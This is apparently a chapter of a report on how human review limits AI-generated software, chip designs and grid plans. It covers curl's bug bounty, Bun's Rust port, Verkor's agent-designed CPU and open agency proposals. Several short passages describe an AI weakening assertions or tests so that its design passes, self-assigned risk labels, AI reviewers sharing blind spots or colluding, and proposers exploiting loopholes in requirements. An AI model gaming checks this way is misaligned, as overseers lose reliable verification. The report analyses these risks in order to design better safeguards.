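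Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written reviews took more than about 63 hours to go from first commit (the first saved change) to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped written review. The company kept up by letting work bypass its reviewers, much as the queue model described earlier would predict for a team that cannot add capacity.

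Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no sign of AI use, and this share barely changed after coding agents arrived. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysts weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors probably account for most of the gap.

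The same analysis found that the review rate for "fleet operators", contributors who use automation heavily, dropped below 30%. The rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysts could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI explains at most part of the difference.

### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. If unreviewed changes had often broken the product within days, developers would have had to undo many more of them, so this is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

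A stable revert rate is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault and traces it to that change. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. Developers with AI tools may also find it quicker to patch a fault than to revert the change that caused it.

Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no records from the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a fix than with a new feature, but this check covered only fixes by the same author in the same repository within two weeks.

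Growth in the number of changes also lowers the measured revert rate, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes three months after merging them, while the number of changes triples each year. Reverts will then make up only about 1.5% of current pull requests. Even at a constant revert rate, tripling the number of changes triples the number of faulty ones.

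In the study, AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means that developers seldom used AI to undo changes. The comparison does not measure how often they undid changes that AI had written. To find that out, a company would have to trace each failure to the change that caused it, or have someone reread a random sample of merged changes.

### Why releases grew less than code

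In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, and an interactive agent writes and edits code while the developer supervises.

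| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, the AI tools, including agents that work unsupervised, increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers attribute the smaller increases in projects and releases to human processes that had not changed, such as reviewing code and launching products.

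Review cannot account for most of the drop. Agents raised lines of code by 741% but pull requests by only 65%, and that drop occurs before review. Part of it may come from AI tools writing longer code for the same job. Review could help explain why releases rose by less than pull requests, but so could testing, release schedules and a shortage of ideas worth shipping. A team that releases every month may put more into each release without releasing more often. The study's six measures of output did not include review time.

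Demirer and colleagues fit a model to the figures in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With that elasticity, even unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by only about 59%, and releases by about 9%. Interactive agents have already exceeded the limit on releases, which they would explain by the help agents also give with later stages. The model fits the autocomplete figures well, but it would fit equally well if the scarce human effort were testing or planning.

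There may also be too few users for all the new software, a problem that faster review would not solve. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

### Choosing what people read

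A team that cannot review every change can sort changes into risk tiers and review the riskiest first. Suppose 100 changes arrive in a week. Twenty affect payments and each has a 10% chance of a serious defect, while the other 80 each have a 1% chance. The reviewers have 20 hours, and spending an hour on a change catches 60% of serious defects. Reviewing 20 changes at random would catch about 0.34 serious defects a week on average, while reviewing the 20 payment changes would catch 1.2.

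The team has to set the tiers before the work arrives, using facts that the generator cannot influence, such as which files a change touches. If the AI tool labels its own change low-risk, that label is only as reliable as the tool. Even good tiers miss some defects, because a change to a harmless-looking shared library can break payment code that uses it. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

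Sampling helps a team check whether its risk tiers are right. If reviewers carefully read 60 randomly chosen changes from the low-risk tier and find no serious defects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the changes in that tier contain a serious defect they would recognise. To get the figure below 1%, they would have to read about 300 and again find none. Sampling does little to stop defects from getting through, because reading 5% of changes catches only about 5% of the defects.

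Limiting the size of pull requests makes each change easier to follow. At the company in the study, AI-written pull requests had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. But an AI tool can split 600 lines into six pull requests in seconds, which leaves reviewers with just as much to read and may make it harder for them to see how the pieces fit together. The limit is most useful when each piece makes sense alone and reviewers can reject one without rejecting the others.

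### Limiting what arrives

Submission limits control how many changes reach reviewers. If reviewers can handle 40 changes a week and 20 people contribute, a limit of two changes per person each week matches that capacity. The limit also makes contributors choose their best work, which moves some of the filtering to the people who know it best. Companies can enforce limits easily, but on public sites a determined person can get around them by opening another account.

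Contributors can also supply proof of testing. For a bug fix, a useful proof is a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The project has to run the test itself, because a contributor can invent results. If the same AI tool wrote both the fix and the test, the same mistake could appear in both and let a wrong fix pass. The test is therefore most useful when it reproduces a failure that someone else reported.

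Under a reputation system, people with a good record get faster or lighter review. In 2026, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people whom existing members have vouched for. Such systems make it harder for newcomers to start, and a record someone earned by writing code by hand is weak evidence of the quality of the code they now get from an agent.

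Some projects seem to review core members' code more closely than other people's, the opposite of what reputation would suggest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people who did not own the code opened 67.5% of pull requests written jointly by people and AI. Contributors with little ownership got these approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Their changes may have been smaller or safer, but reviewers may also have been less careful.

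An outright ban is the simplest rule to state. The project behind the programming language Zig forbids AI-written bug reports, pull requests and comments. A ban saves reviewers from arguing about each case and leaves them more time for newcomers who may become regular contributors. But nobody can reliably detect AI-written code, so a ban depends on contributors' honesty, and it also rejects good work.

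LLVM, a large open-source collection of compiler tools, adopted a middle course in early 2026. Contributors may use any tool, but they have to read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to. They remain responsible for the change and must be able to answer questions about it. The project asks them to disclose substantial AI use and forbids agents from posting without a person's approval. It also forbids using AI on the easy tasks set aside for beginners, because those tasks are meant to teach people.

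The test behind these rules is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. Maintainers who think a change fails that test can send a standard reply instead of a detailed review. This makes contributors, who benefit from the fast generator, responsible for checking the code first. Maintainers cannot directly see whether a contributor has read the code, but they can often tell from the answers to their questions.

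### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of its founder, Daniel Stenberg. In April 2019 the project began paying people for reports of security flaws, through a company called HackerOne. The Stack reports that the programme led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000, or about $1,150 each.

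Stenberg estimated that the share of reports confirmed fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. If a report takes the team three hours in total to assess, the time spent per real flaw rose from less than 20 hours to more than 60. In mid-2025 the project was receiving only about two reports a week, and he judged about a fifth of them to be "slop", meaning careless AI output. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability.

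In a post quoted in LWN's *The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, Stenberg wrote that false reports took "a serious mental toll" and sometimes took a long time to debunk. He had already tried several of the methods described above. According to LWN, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could create new accounts. He also shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat but not enough.

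Curl's bug bounties gave people a reason to keep submitting reports. If a report takes five minutes to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, it is worth $10 on average to the sender, however long the curl team spends reviewing it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the programme would end on 31 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

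Even then, some AI-assisted reports were useful. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that led to corrections. An effective ban on AI would have kept those out too.

curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, after finding GitHub's reporting system inadequate. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved.

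His explanation is plausible, because ending payments could drive away people who invented flaws but could not improve the remaining reports. Still, the payments stopped only weeks before the improvement, so both changes may have contributed. The team's time is better spent on good reports, but they take longer to handle than bad ones because somebody has to confirm the flaw, fix it and tell users, so the bottleneck remains.

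### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and in 2026 used AI agents to translate it into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) disclosed that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he did much of the translation with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

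The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ported Bun from Zig to Rust. He set up four copies of the code with 16 agents working on each, and they translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two AI reviews checked every commit for faults. None of the code compiled at first, and the agents needed about 12 more hours to clear some 1,600 compiler errors. The whole port took 11 days.

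The final pull request added more than a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 62 working weeks to read them. Sumner instead monitored the agents and read their output for problems. When he found any, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), he had Claude change the process that produced the code. This takes far less time than correcting each file, provided the mistakes follow a pattern.

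Bun's test suite, which contains a million assertions, was the main check. The tests do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could check both the old and new versions. The old code also served as a detailed specification for the new code. The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of memory error, except in sections marked as unsafe. The AI reviews were a weaker safeguard, since AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

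There is little independent evidence about later defects. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner wrote that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison confirmed that his copy contained the new version. By 19 July, Bun's developers had released it to the public only as a "canary", an early build for people willing to test it.

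Sumner's employer makes the model that did the work, and a lack of complaints doesn't show how many defects remain. But Claude Code runs on millions of devices, so a serious fault in the parts of Bun that it uses would probably have surfaced within a month. Its use is much weaker evidence about the other parts.

Few pull requests come with a checker this good. Bun's developers had built up the tests over several years, and the port was meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to decide what the tests should expect.

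## Using AI to check AI-generated chip designs

Bun's developers could test the port against the old version. Designers of RISC-V processors can similarly test their designs against Spike, the reference model for Ibex. An AI agent that designs such a processor can therefore check its work against answers it did not produce.

### A processor from a 219-word document

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, describe an experiment at their start-up, Verkor. They gave an AI agent called Design Conductor a 219-word requirements document for a small processor core, later named VerCore. The document asked for a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It also listed the instructions the core had to support and the signals connecting it to memory, and set a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction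 on average. Within those limits, the agent was to score as high as possible on CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors. It also had the instruction set manuals, a compiler, open-source layout tools and Spike.

Twelve hours later the agent had produced several versions of the core, each with RTL and a finished layout. The fastest reached 1.48 GHz in timing analysis, 7.5% below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Verkor compares this to a 1.2 GHz Intel Celeron, a low-cost processor.

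The agent wrote a design proposal, which another agent in the system reviewed, and then wrote the RTL and a testbench for each module. Once the modules passed, it built a testbench for the whole core that ran a program and compared the core's register writes and memory accesses with Spike's.

In one early run, the third register write went to the wrong register. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table and wrote a short Python script to search it. The agent found that the core had already fetched the instruction after a jump and executed it instead of discarding it. The comparison had exposed the error within a few instructions of its cause.

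### What Verkor did not show

Nobody has manufactured VerCore. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that Verkor had validated it only in simulation. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but does not match any factory's, so a company would have to redo the layout before making the chip. Verkor's paper describes the core as "Linux-capable" in its title but does not report running Linux on it, and the requirements document does not include interrupts or privileged modes, which Linux normally needs.

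The agent ran many test programs, but Krishna and colleagues name only two, CoreMark and MD5, and give no coverage figures. MD5 calculates a short fingerprint of a file without multiplication, so it cannot test the core's multiplier. Programs like these rarely create the unusual conditions that Ibex's random tests do. The evidence so far shows that VerCore runs some programs correctly, which is still remarkable for 12 hours of unattended work.

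Later work has tested similar designs instead of VerCore itself. In the preprint *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu, an independent researcher, used publicly available Claude models on one desktop computer to design a simpler RISC-V core. It reached 1.5 GHz with the same academic kit. The four runs took 2 hours 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of computing at the model's public prices. Every design passed 40 standard RISC-V test programs, both as RTL and as a netlist after layout.

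Those programs mostly test one instruction at a time, so they provide little evidence about rare combinations. Hsu also mentions a separate set of ten runs that averaged 2.8 RTL bugs each. That count can include only the bugs that some check exposed.

### Requirements that a program can measure

Krishna and colleagues learned that they had to write the requirements precisely and in a form the agent could measure. When they left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a processor that was much slower on branches. The agent responded to the limit by adding a cycle counter to its testbench and working until the design met the target. In the LessWrong post *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V CPU*, a compiler developer copied the requirements document and warned that the document is less simple than it looks, because few readers would have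 known to include that limit.

The agent could also correct its own misunderstandings when a tool measured the result. It sometimes reasoned about RTL as if the hardware executed it line by line, like software, and once concluded that removing lines of code would shorten the slowest route through the circuit. The timing reports showed otherwise, so the mistake wasted time but did not reach the final design. No tool similarly measures whether a specification has left something out.

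Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide such systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*, the Verkor team estimates that a production-ready chip would take five to ten experts. Verkor also expects teams to move verification work to the start of a project, so that an agent has a test of the whole design before it writes any RTL. This is sensible, but the agent's speed would then depend on how quickly people can write that test.

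### Larger designs without an exact reference

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) describes four more designs from an improved version of the agent. The largest, VerTQ, speeds up language models by compressing the data they keep in memory. Designing it took the agent about 80 hours and cost 12 times as much in computing as designing VerCore.

The agent used a software version of the compression method as its reference, but the chip's outputs did not match it exactly. The agent had saved space by using 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers more coarsely, wherever it could. Each difference could have been harmless rounding or a bug, so the agent traced them one by one. Most were harmless, but one came from a faulty formula for exponentials, which the agent replaced. A testbench that ignored small differences might have missed this bug.

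Simulation was also too slow for a realistic test. The agent ran all 36 layers of a small language model on only 64 tokens (words or word fragments). Krishna and colleagues say that testing on 32,000 tokens would need an emulator or a large group of servers.

Even a tiny design took a lot of checking. For a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, the agent generated 918,000 tests using NumPy, a widely used Python library, as the reference. The tests covered about one in every 20 trillion possible input pairs. Most of the agent's computing on this unit went into tests, and it used about twice as much computing on the unit as on the whole VerCore processor. Intel replaced testing with proof for this kind of arithmetic unit, so a formal tool would probably have given stronger evidence.

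Verification and meeting the clock rate used the most computing across these designs, but Krishna and colleagues identify human review as the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through speed, power and area before the agent starts. Their account of the bottleneck is credible because Verkor sells the agent and has no reason to exaggerate this problem.

### Turning a requirement into an assertion

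Verkor's agent mostly compared designs with reference software. Other systems use language models to write assertions. An engineer gives the model a passage of the specification, and often the RTL too. The model writes an assertion in SystemVerilog, the usual language for this, and a tool checks the syntax. If the tool reports an error or finds a case that breaks the assertion, the model gets the message and tries again.

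According to Zheng and colleagues, a useful assertion must be valid code, express the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals at the right clock cycles. A tool on its own can confirm only the first.

Suppose a specification says that a unit must grant every request within four cycles, and the model writes the assertion "whenever a request arrives, a grant follows within four cycles." Requests arrive in cycles 1 and 2, but the unit loses the second one and sends a single grant in cycle 3. The assertion passes because it checks each request separately, and cycle 3 is within four cycles of both. A model checker could prove the assertion for all inputs. To catch the fault, the assertion would have to count requests and grants, or match each grant to its request.

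Automatic retries can hide design errors. If an assertion requires a unit to grant a request in four cycles and the unit takes five, the model can fix the unit or change "four" to "five" in the assertion, and the tool will accept either. Engineers can prevent this by approving the important assertions themselves and not letting the model edit them.

Some systems write assertions before the RTL exists and others write them afterwards. A model given the RTL can use its signal names, but its assertions may describe what the design does, including its bugs, instead of what the specification requires. A model given only the specification can't copy those bugs, but someone has to connect its assertions to the actual signals.

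Engineers can test a set of assertions by planting bugs in the design and counting how many the assertions detect. If they detect only 60 of 100 planted bugs, the set is too weak. A high score is less informative, because planted bugs are usually small changes to existing code and seldom resemble a missing feature.

### How well models write tests

In 2025, Nathaniel Pinckney and colleagues published Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems, a broad benchmark of 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. The problems cover writing, checking and debugging RTL. The best models at the time solved at most 34% of the code-writing problems, and multi-step verification tasks for agents were especially hard. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, so the 34% figure is out of date.

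*UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that verifies single blocks from start to finish. Models are trained on far more Python than SystemVerilog, so UCAgent converts the RTL into a Python package and has the model write all its tests in Python. It divides the work into 31 stages, and the model can move to the next stage only when an automatic check accepts its output. The model also labels every item it takes from the specification. A program then checks that each label appears in the coverage list and in at least one test, which catches requirements the model later dropped.

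The researchers ran UCAgent with three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Most runs took between 40 minutes and three hours. On an integer divider of about 1,000 lines, all three models reached more than 97% code coverage. On a serial-port controller and an arithmetic unit, coverage was usually between 70% and 80%. On a more complex cache unit, it ranged from 55% to 91%.

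The functional coverage figures look better, but each model wrote its own list of situations to cover and could raise its percentage by listing fewer. GPT-5 reached 100% every time with an average of 73 items, while Claude listed an average of 137. Code coverage is a fairer comparison, and Claude averaged 85.9% on it and Qwen 74.7%.

The strongest evidence for UCAgent is that it found three previously unknown bugs in a floating-point adder while running Claude. The bugs affected special values in two 16-bit number formats. UCAgent could not finish checking a 155,408-line memory-management block by itself, but UCAgent and an engineer together finished within eight hours. Wang and colleagues did not plant known bugs in the designs, so their results do not show what share of bugs the tests would catch.

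### Finding and repairing faults

A failed check can also help a model repair a design. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) describes a bug that researchers planted in a RISC-V processor, in the logic that watches memory traffic to keep stored copies of data consistent. A language model could not fix the bug from the code alone. When the researchers added one failing assertion to the request, the model identified the cause and wrote a correct patch without being told where the bug was. This is one example, chosen to illustrate the method.

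Models can also look for faults without a failing test. *VSpector* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from the written RISC-V specification, finds the RTL that should implement each one, and uses a language model to check whether the two agree. Engineers don't need to build a reference model or write formal properties first, but they have to confirm each suspected violation, which is much easier if they can write a short program that triggers it.

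Faster hardware can give agents better information. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), agents improved a processor step by step and ran promising versions on an FPGA board. A full run of 8,000 CoreMark rounds took 3.9 hours to simulate but 24.5 minutes on the board, including FPGA preparation.

One change to the processor's prediction circuits looked like an improvement in a ten-round test. Over 8,000 rounds on the board, the changed processor took almost 10% more clock cycles than the old one. An agent then simulated the rounds one at a time and found that the slowdown began at round 238. A circuit that predicts when a load must wait for earlier stores had entered a state it could not leave. The processor still gave the right answers, so it would have passed a test that checked only correctness. The ten-round test would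 also have missed a functional bug that first appeared at round 238.

The project also kept human involvement small. For the three changes that Itoh and Kadomoto recorded in detail, the person in charge sent 11 messages, while the agents ran 115 simulations. The agents considered 29 versions, simulated 27, prepared six for the FPGA and ran two on the board. Using quick checks to filter versions before slower tests worked because the last test was close to real use.

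### How widely engineers use AI

In the 2026 industry survey, 82.8% of the 604 participants use AI beyond pilot projects, but Verification Academy reports that only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey counts older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% does not mean that most teams let language models write their tests.

Participants named integration with existing tools, access to good data, and trust in the results as the main barriers. Cost was not among them. The benefits participants reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. These are engineers' own impressions, and the adoption figures do not show whether projects that use AI let fewer bugs escape. Verification Academy recommends measuring results such as the time it takes to find a bug's cause.

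Tool makers claim much larger gains. Cadence, for example, says AI cut a five-week loop to less than a day. Judging that claim requires knowing how many bugs each loop found. The closest independent measurements are of much smaller jobs. UCAgent's runs took hours, but each covered a single block, and on some blocks they left a fifth or more of the code unexercised.

### Checking for consistency with G-QED

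Chen and colleagues argue that when AI produces designs faster, verification effort grows in proportion. They add that AI verification tools that only match current practice would not solve the problem, because serious bugs already escape projects that reach 100% coverage. They also attribute the lack of a productivity boost so far to the large number of bugs in AI-written RTL.

Their report summarises a December 2024 workshop, and its judgement of the models' RTL looks dated now that agents can produce working cores. But its main argument still fits the evidence. Verkor's newer agent used much of its computing for verification, yet people could not review designs as quickly as the agent produced them.

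The workshop proposed combining AI with a formal method called Generalized Quick Error Detection (G-QED). G-QED checks whether a design is consistent with itself, meaning that the same action, starting from the same stored values, must give the same result whatever happened earlier. Engineers therefore do not have to write a full specification or a long list of assertions.

Suppose an accelerator keeps a running total. One sequence of inputs adds 10, and another adds 7 and then 3. Both leave a total of 10, so adding 5 must give the same answer after either sequence. If the design loses part of the sum when two additions arrive close together, the answers will differ. A model checker can search all such pairs of sequences up to a certain length for a mismatch. Engineers have to specify which stored values matter, but not how addition works.

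A consistency check would miss a design that always subtracts, because its results would still be consistent. Engineers need a separate test that each action gives the right result from a simple starting state, which is much easier than testing the action after every possible sequence of earlier actions.

Saranyu Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who developed G-QED, reported in 2023 that it cut the verification of industrial designs from 370 person-days to 21 and found bugs that the usual process had missed. The gain is large, but it is the developers' own result, and one of them, Subhasish Mitra, also helped write the workshop report. The case for using G-QED with AI is still persuasive, because the model that writes the design does not have to write the checks. When G-QED finds a mismatch, it produces a specific failing sequence that a model can use to repair the design. Chen and colleagues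 list several open problems, including how to ensure that an automatic repair is correct and does not slow the design down.

### When the design and its tests share a mistake

A common-mode error is a particular risk when one model writes both the RTL and the tests. The integer divider in UCAgent's evaluation shows how this could happen. The smallest signed 32-bit integer is −2^31. Dividing it by −1 should give 2^31, which is one more than the largest. The RISC-V specification requires the processor to return −2^31 instead. Qwen repeatedly wrote tests that expected a different result, while Claude and GPT-5 got it right.

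Qwen's mistake was visible because people had already written and verified the divider. If Qwen had also written the divider and made the same mistake there, the test would have passed.

Suppose a specification has 200 tricky requirements and the designer misreads 5% of them, or ten. A test writer who independently makes the same mistake on 5% of those ten would miss half a defect on average. A test writer who repeats half of the designer's mistakes would miss an average of five. The two test writers may look equally skilled when they check someone else's design.

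The 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, mentioned earlier, produced detailed figures on shared mistakes. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs, one each, from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the main trial of a million inputs, a program first had to pass 200 tests.

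Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared failures came from different programmers making the same mistake in a difficult piece of geometry. Several, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when precision is limited.

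Using separate programs still helped. On average, a majority vote among three of the 27 would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on only about one. The programmers were students working on one problem, so the exact numbers would differ elsewhere, but professionals also find the same parts of a specification hard.

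Language models may have more in common than the students did, because AI companies train them on much of the same text. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

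These studies used multiple-choice questions and general tasks, so they don't show how often two models would write the same wrong test for a chip. But they make it unsafe to assume that a second model's errors are independent of the first's. This matters most for the most capable models, which companies are most likely to use.

### Which kinds of independence help

The most useful separation is in where the expected answer comes from. The table compares some possible sources.

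| Source of the expected answer | Example | Mistakes that may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new session | An agent reviews its own system's proposal | Most misreadings of the specification |
| A different model | Claude writes tests for Qwen's design | Mistakes common to models with similar training |
| An engineer who has not seen the RTL | A test plan written from the specification | Passages that confuse people and models alike |
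| Established software | Spike or NumPy | Errors in a shared standard, or features the software does not cover |
| A consistency rule | G-QED | A design that is wrong in the same way every time |
| Real software on an FPGA | Itoh and Kadomoto's processor | Conditions that the software rarely produces |

Established software is the best reference model where it exists, because thousands of people have used it and would probably have noticed common errors. It exists for processors, encryption and arithmetic, which are also the designs that AI developers like to demonstrate. For a new kind of chip, the team usually has to write the reference model itself. If an AI system writes the model, it should work from the specification without seeing the RTL, and preferably a different AI system should write the RTL.

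Using two models costs little and exposes some mistakes, as in the divider example. When their answers differ, an engineer can look up the disputed sentence in the specification instead of reviewing every test. People still need to read the requirements the models agree on if a mistake there would be expensive.

A team can measure how much a second checker adds by planting bugs in a design. If two checkers each catch 80 of 100 planted bugs and their misses are independent, they would both miss about four. If they both miss 15, the second checker catches only five of the 20 bugs that the first missed. The team would then do better to try a different kind of check before adding a third similar checker. The planted bugs should include misread requirements as well as small code changes, because a designer and a checker are most likely to share misreadings.

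## Evaluating AI-generated plans before they are carried out

Proposals for using AI systems to plan actions such as building a factory, developing a drug or changing how a power grid runs are also based on independence between designer and checker. These proposals add a third role, the systems that carry out the plan, and leave people to choose among the plans that pass checking.

### Separating proposers, critics and actors

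In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued against letting one opaque AI agent plan, judge and act. He noted that people already ask language models for many different outputs and discard most of them, and he proposed doing the same with plans.

| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers | A goal, a budget and perhaps a rough sketch | Several different plans, written out |
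| Critics | The plans | Comparisons and objections that help to select one |
| Task agents | One limited step, with a schedule and a budget | The result of that step |
| Monitors | The results so far | Reasons to revise or stop the plan |

Because separate systems carry out the plan, the proposer has to write it in a form that others can follow, and a poor explanation is a good reason to reject a plan. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car, where decisions take a fraction of a second, but he recommends separate roles for long projects that need many skills. One very capable model could fill all the roles, but the critics might then share the proposer's mistakes.

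Drexler describes people as directing the whole process but doesn't specify at which points they decide. David Dalrymple (davidad) gives a more specific design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). AI systems first help people write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a formal statement of what they want. Other systems then search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well in the model, while a simulator looks for the worst ways it could go wrong. A program picks a compromise between the wishes of the people affected. Those people receive a report comparing the proposed policy with what would happen if nothing changed, then vote on whether to use it. If they approve it, the policy hands short, limited tasks to simpler systems.

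Critics of this approach object that a system able to write excellent plans for hard problems is already dangerous, whatever role it is given. Drexler's defenders reply that the design relies on the difficulty of getting several independent systems to collude, not on the systems being weak. That is a reasonable hope if the systems are independent, but AI reviewers that share a blind spot can miss the same bad plan without colluding.

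### A grid plan from proposal to approval

A hypothetical example shows where a backlog forms. Suppose a windy northern region sends power to the south over three lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts. No other lines connect the two regions. The operator limits the total to 2,000 megawatts so that if one line fails, the other two can carry everything. On windy days this limit forces the wind farms to cut their output, so the operator asks an AI system for ways to send more power south without building another line.

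The system returns 1,000 plans. One of them raises the limit to 2,600 megawatts and adds an automatic control that cuts northern wind output by 600 megawatts if a line fails. The two remaining lines would each carry 1,300 megawatts for a few seconds, then 1,000. They can tolerate the brief overload because they heat up slowly. If the old limit holds back wind power for 1,500 hours a year and a megawatt-hour is worth £50, the plan is worth up to £45 million a year.

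Software does the first checks. Suppose the grid has 500 lines and transformers, and a program calculates the flows after the loss of each one under 100 combinations of weather and demand. At a hundredth of a second per calculation, that takes about eight minutes per plan, and 100 computers can screen all 1,000 plans in under an hour and a half. Slower simulations of the seconds after each failure then rule out all but ten plans. Each of these takes perhaps 80 hours of an engineer's time to examine, so one engineer would need 20 weeks for all ten. The proposer could produce another thousand plans overnight.

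Engineers spend much of their time checking the assumptions behind the simulations. In this example, one of them notices that two of the three lines hang from the same towers. The software treats them as separate, but a storm could bring down both. The third line would then overload and disconnect, and the south would lose everything it was importing. The south keeps enough reserve to replace 2,000 megawatts, but under the new plan it could lose 2,600, and some customers would be cut off.

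No filter caught this because each one considered the loss of only one line at a time. A mathematical proof covering every kind of weather would have missed it for the same reason. The software could test all 124,750 pairs of failures in about 35 hours of computing per plan, which is practical for ten finalists. But the software would then also reject good plans because of pairs that will almost certainly never fail together, so someone still has to decide which pairs matter.

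The engineers recommend the plan with conditions. The operator must keep the old limit whenever a storm is forecast or reserves are low. For the first month, the automatic control only records what it would have done. Then the operator deliberately disconnects one line on a calm day, when little power is flowing, to see whether the control responds. After that, the limit rises by 100 megawatts a month, and control-room staff can restore the old limit at any time. The operator's managers approve each increase, but a regulator or government, not the engineers, must decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable in return for cheaper power.

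### Which engineering methods carry over

The grid plan differs from a chip design in four ways, and each one weakens some of the engineers' methods more than others.

A grid operator can state some requirements exactly, such as the most power a line may carry, but cannot list everything that people would object to in a plan. Partial requirements can still rule out bad plans, so staged filters also work well here. Meeting those requirements does not show that a plan is acceptable, and people's time is best spent checking what they leave out. Where possible, requirements should be ones that a plan can fully satisfy. Once a plan meets "no line above its rating", the proposer has nothing more to gain, but under "as little strain on the lines as possible" the proposer can keep gaining by searching for loopholes.

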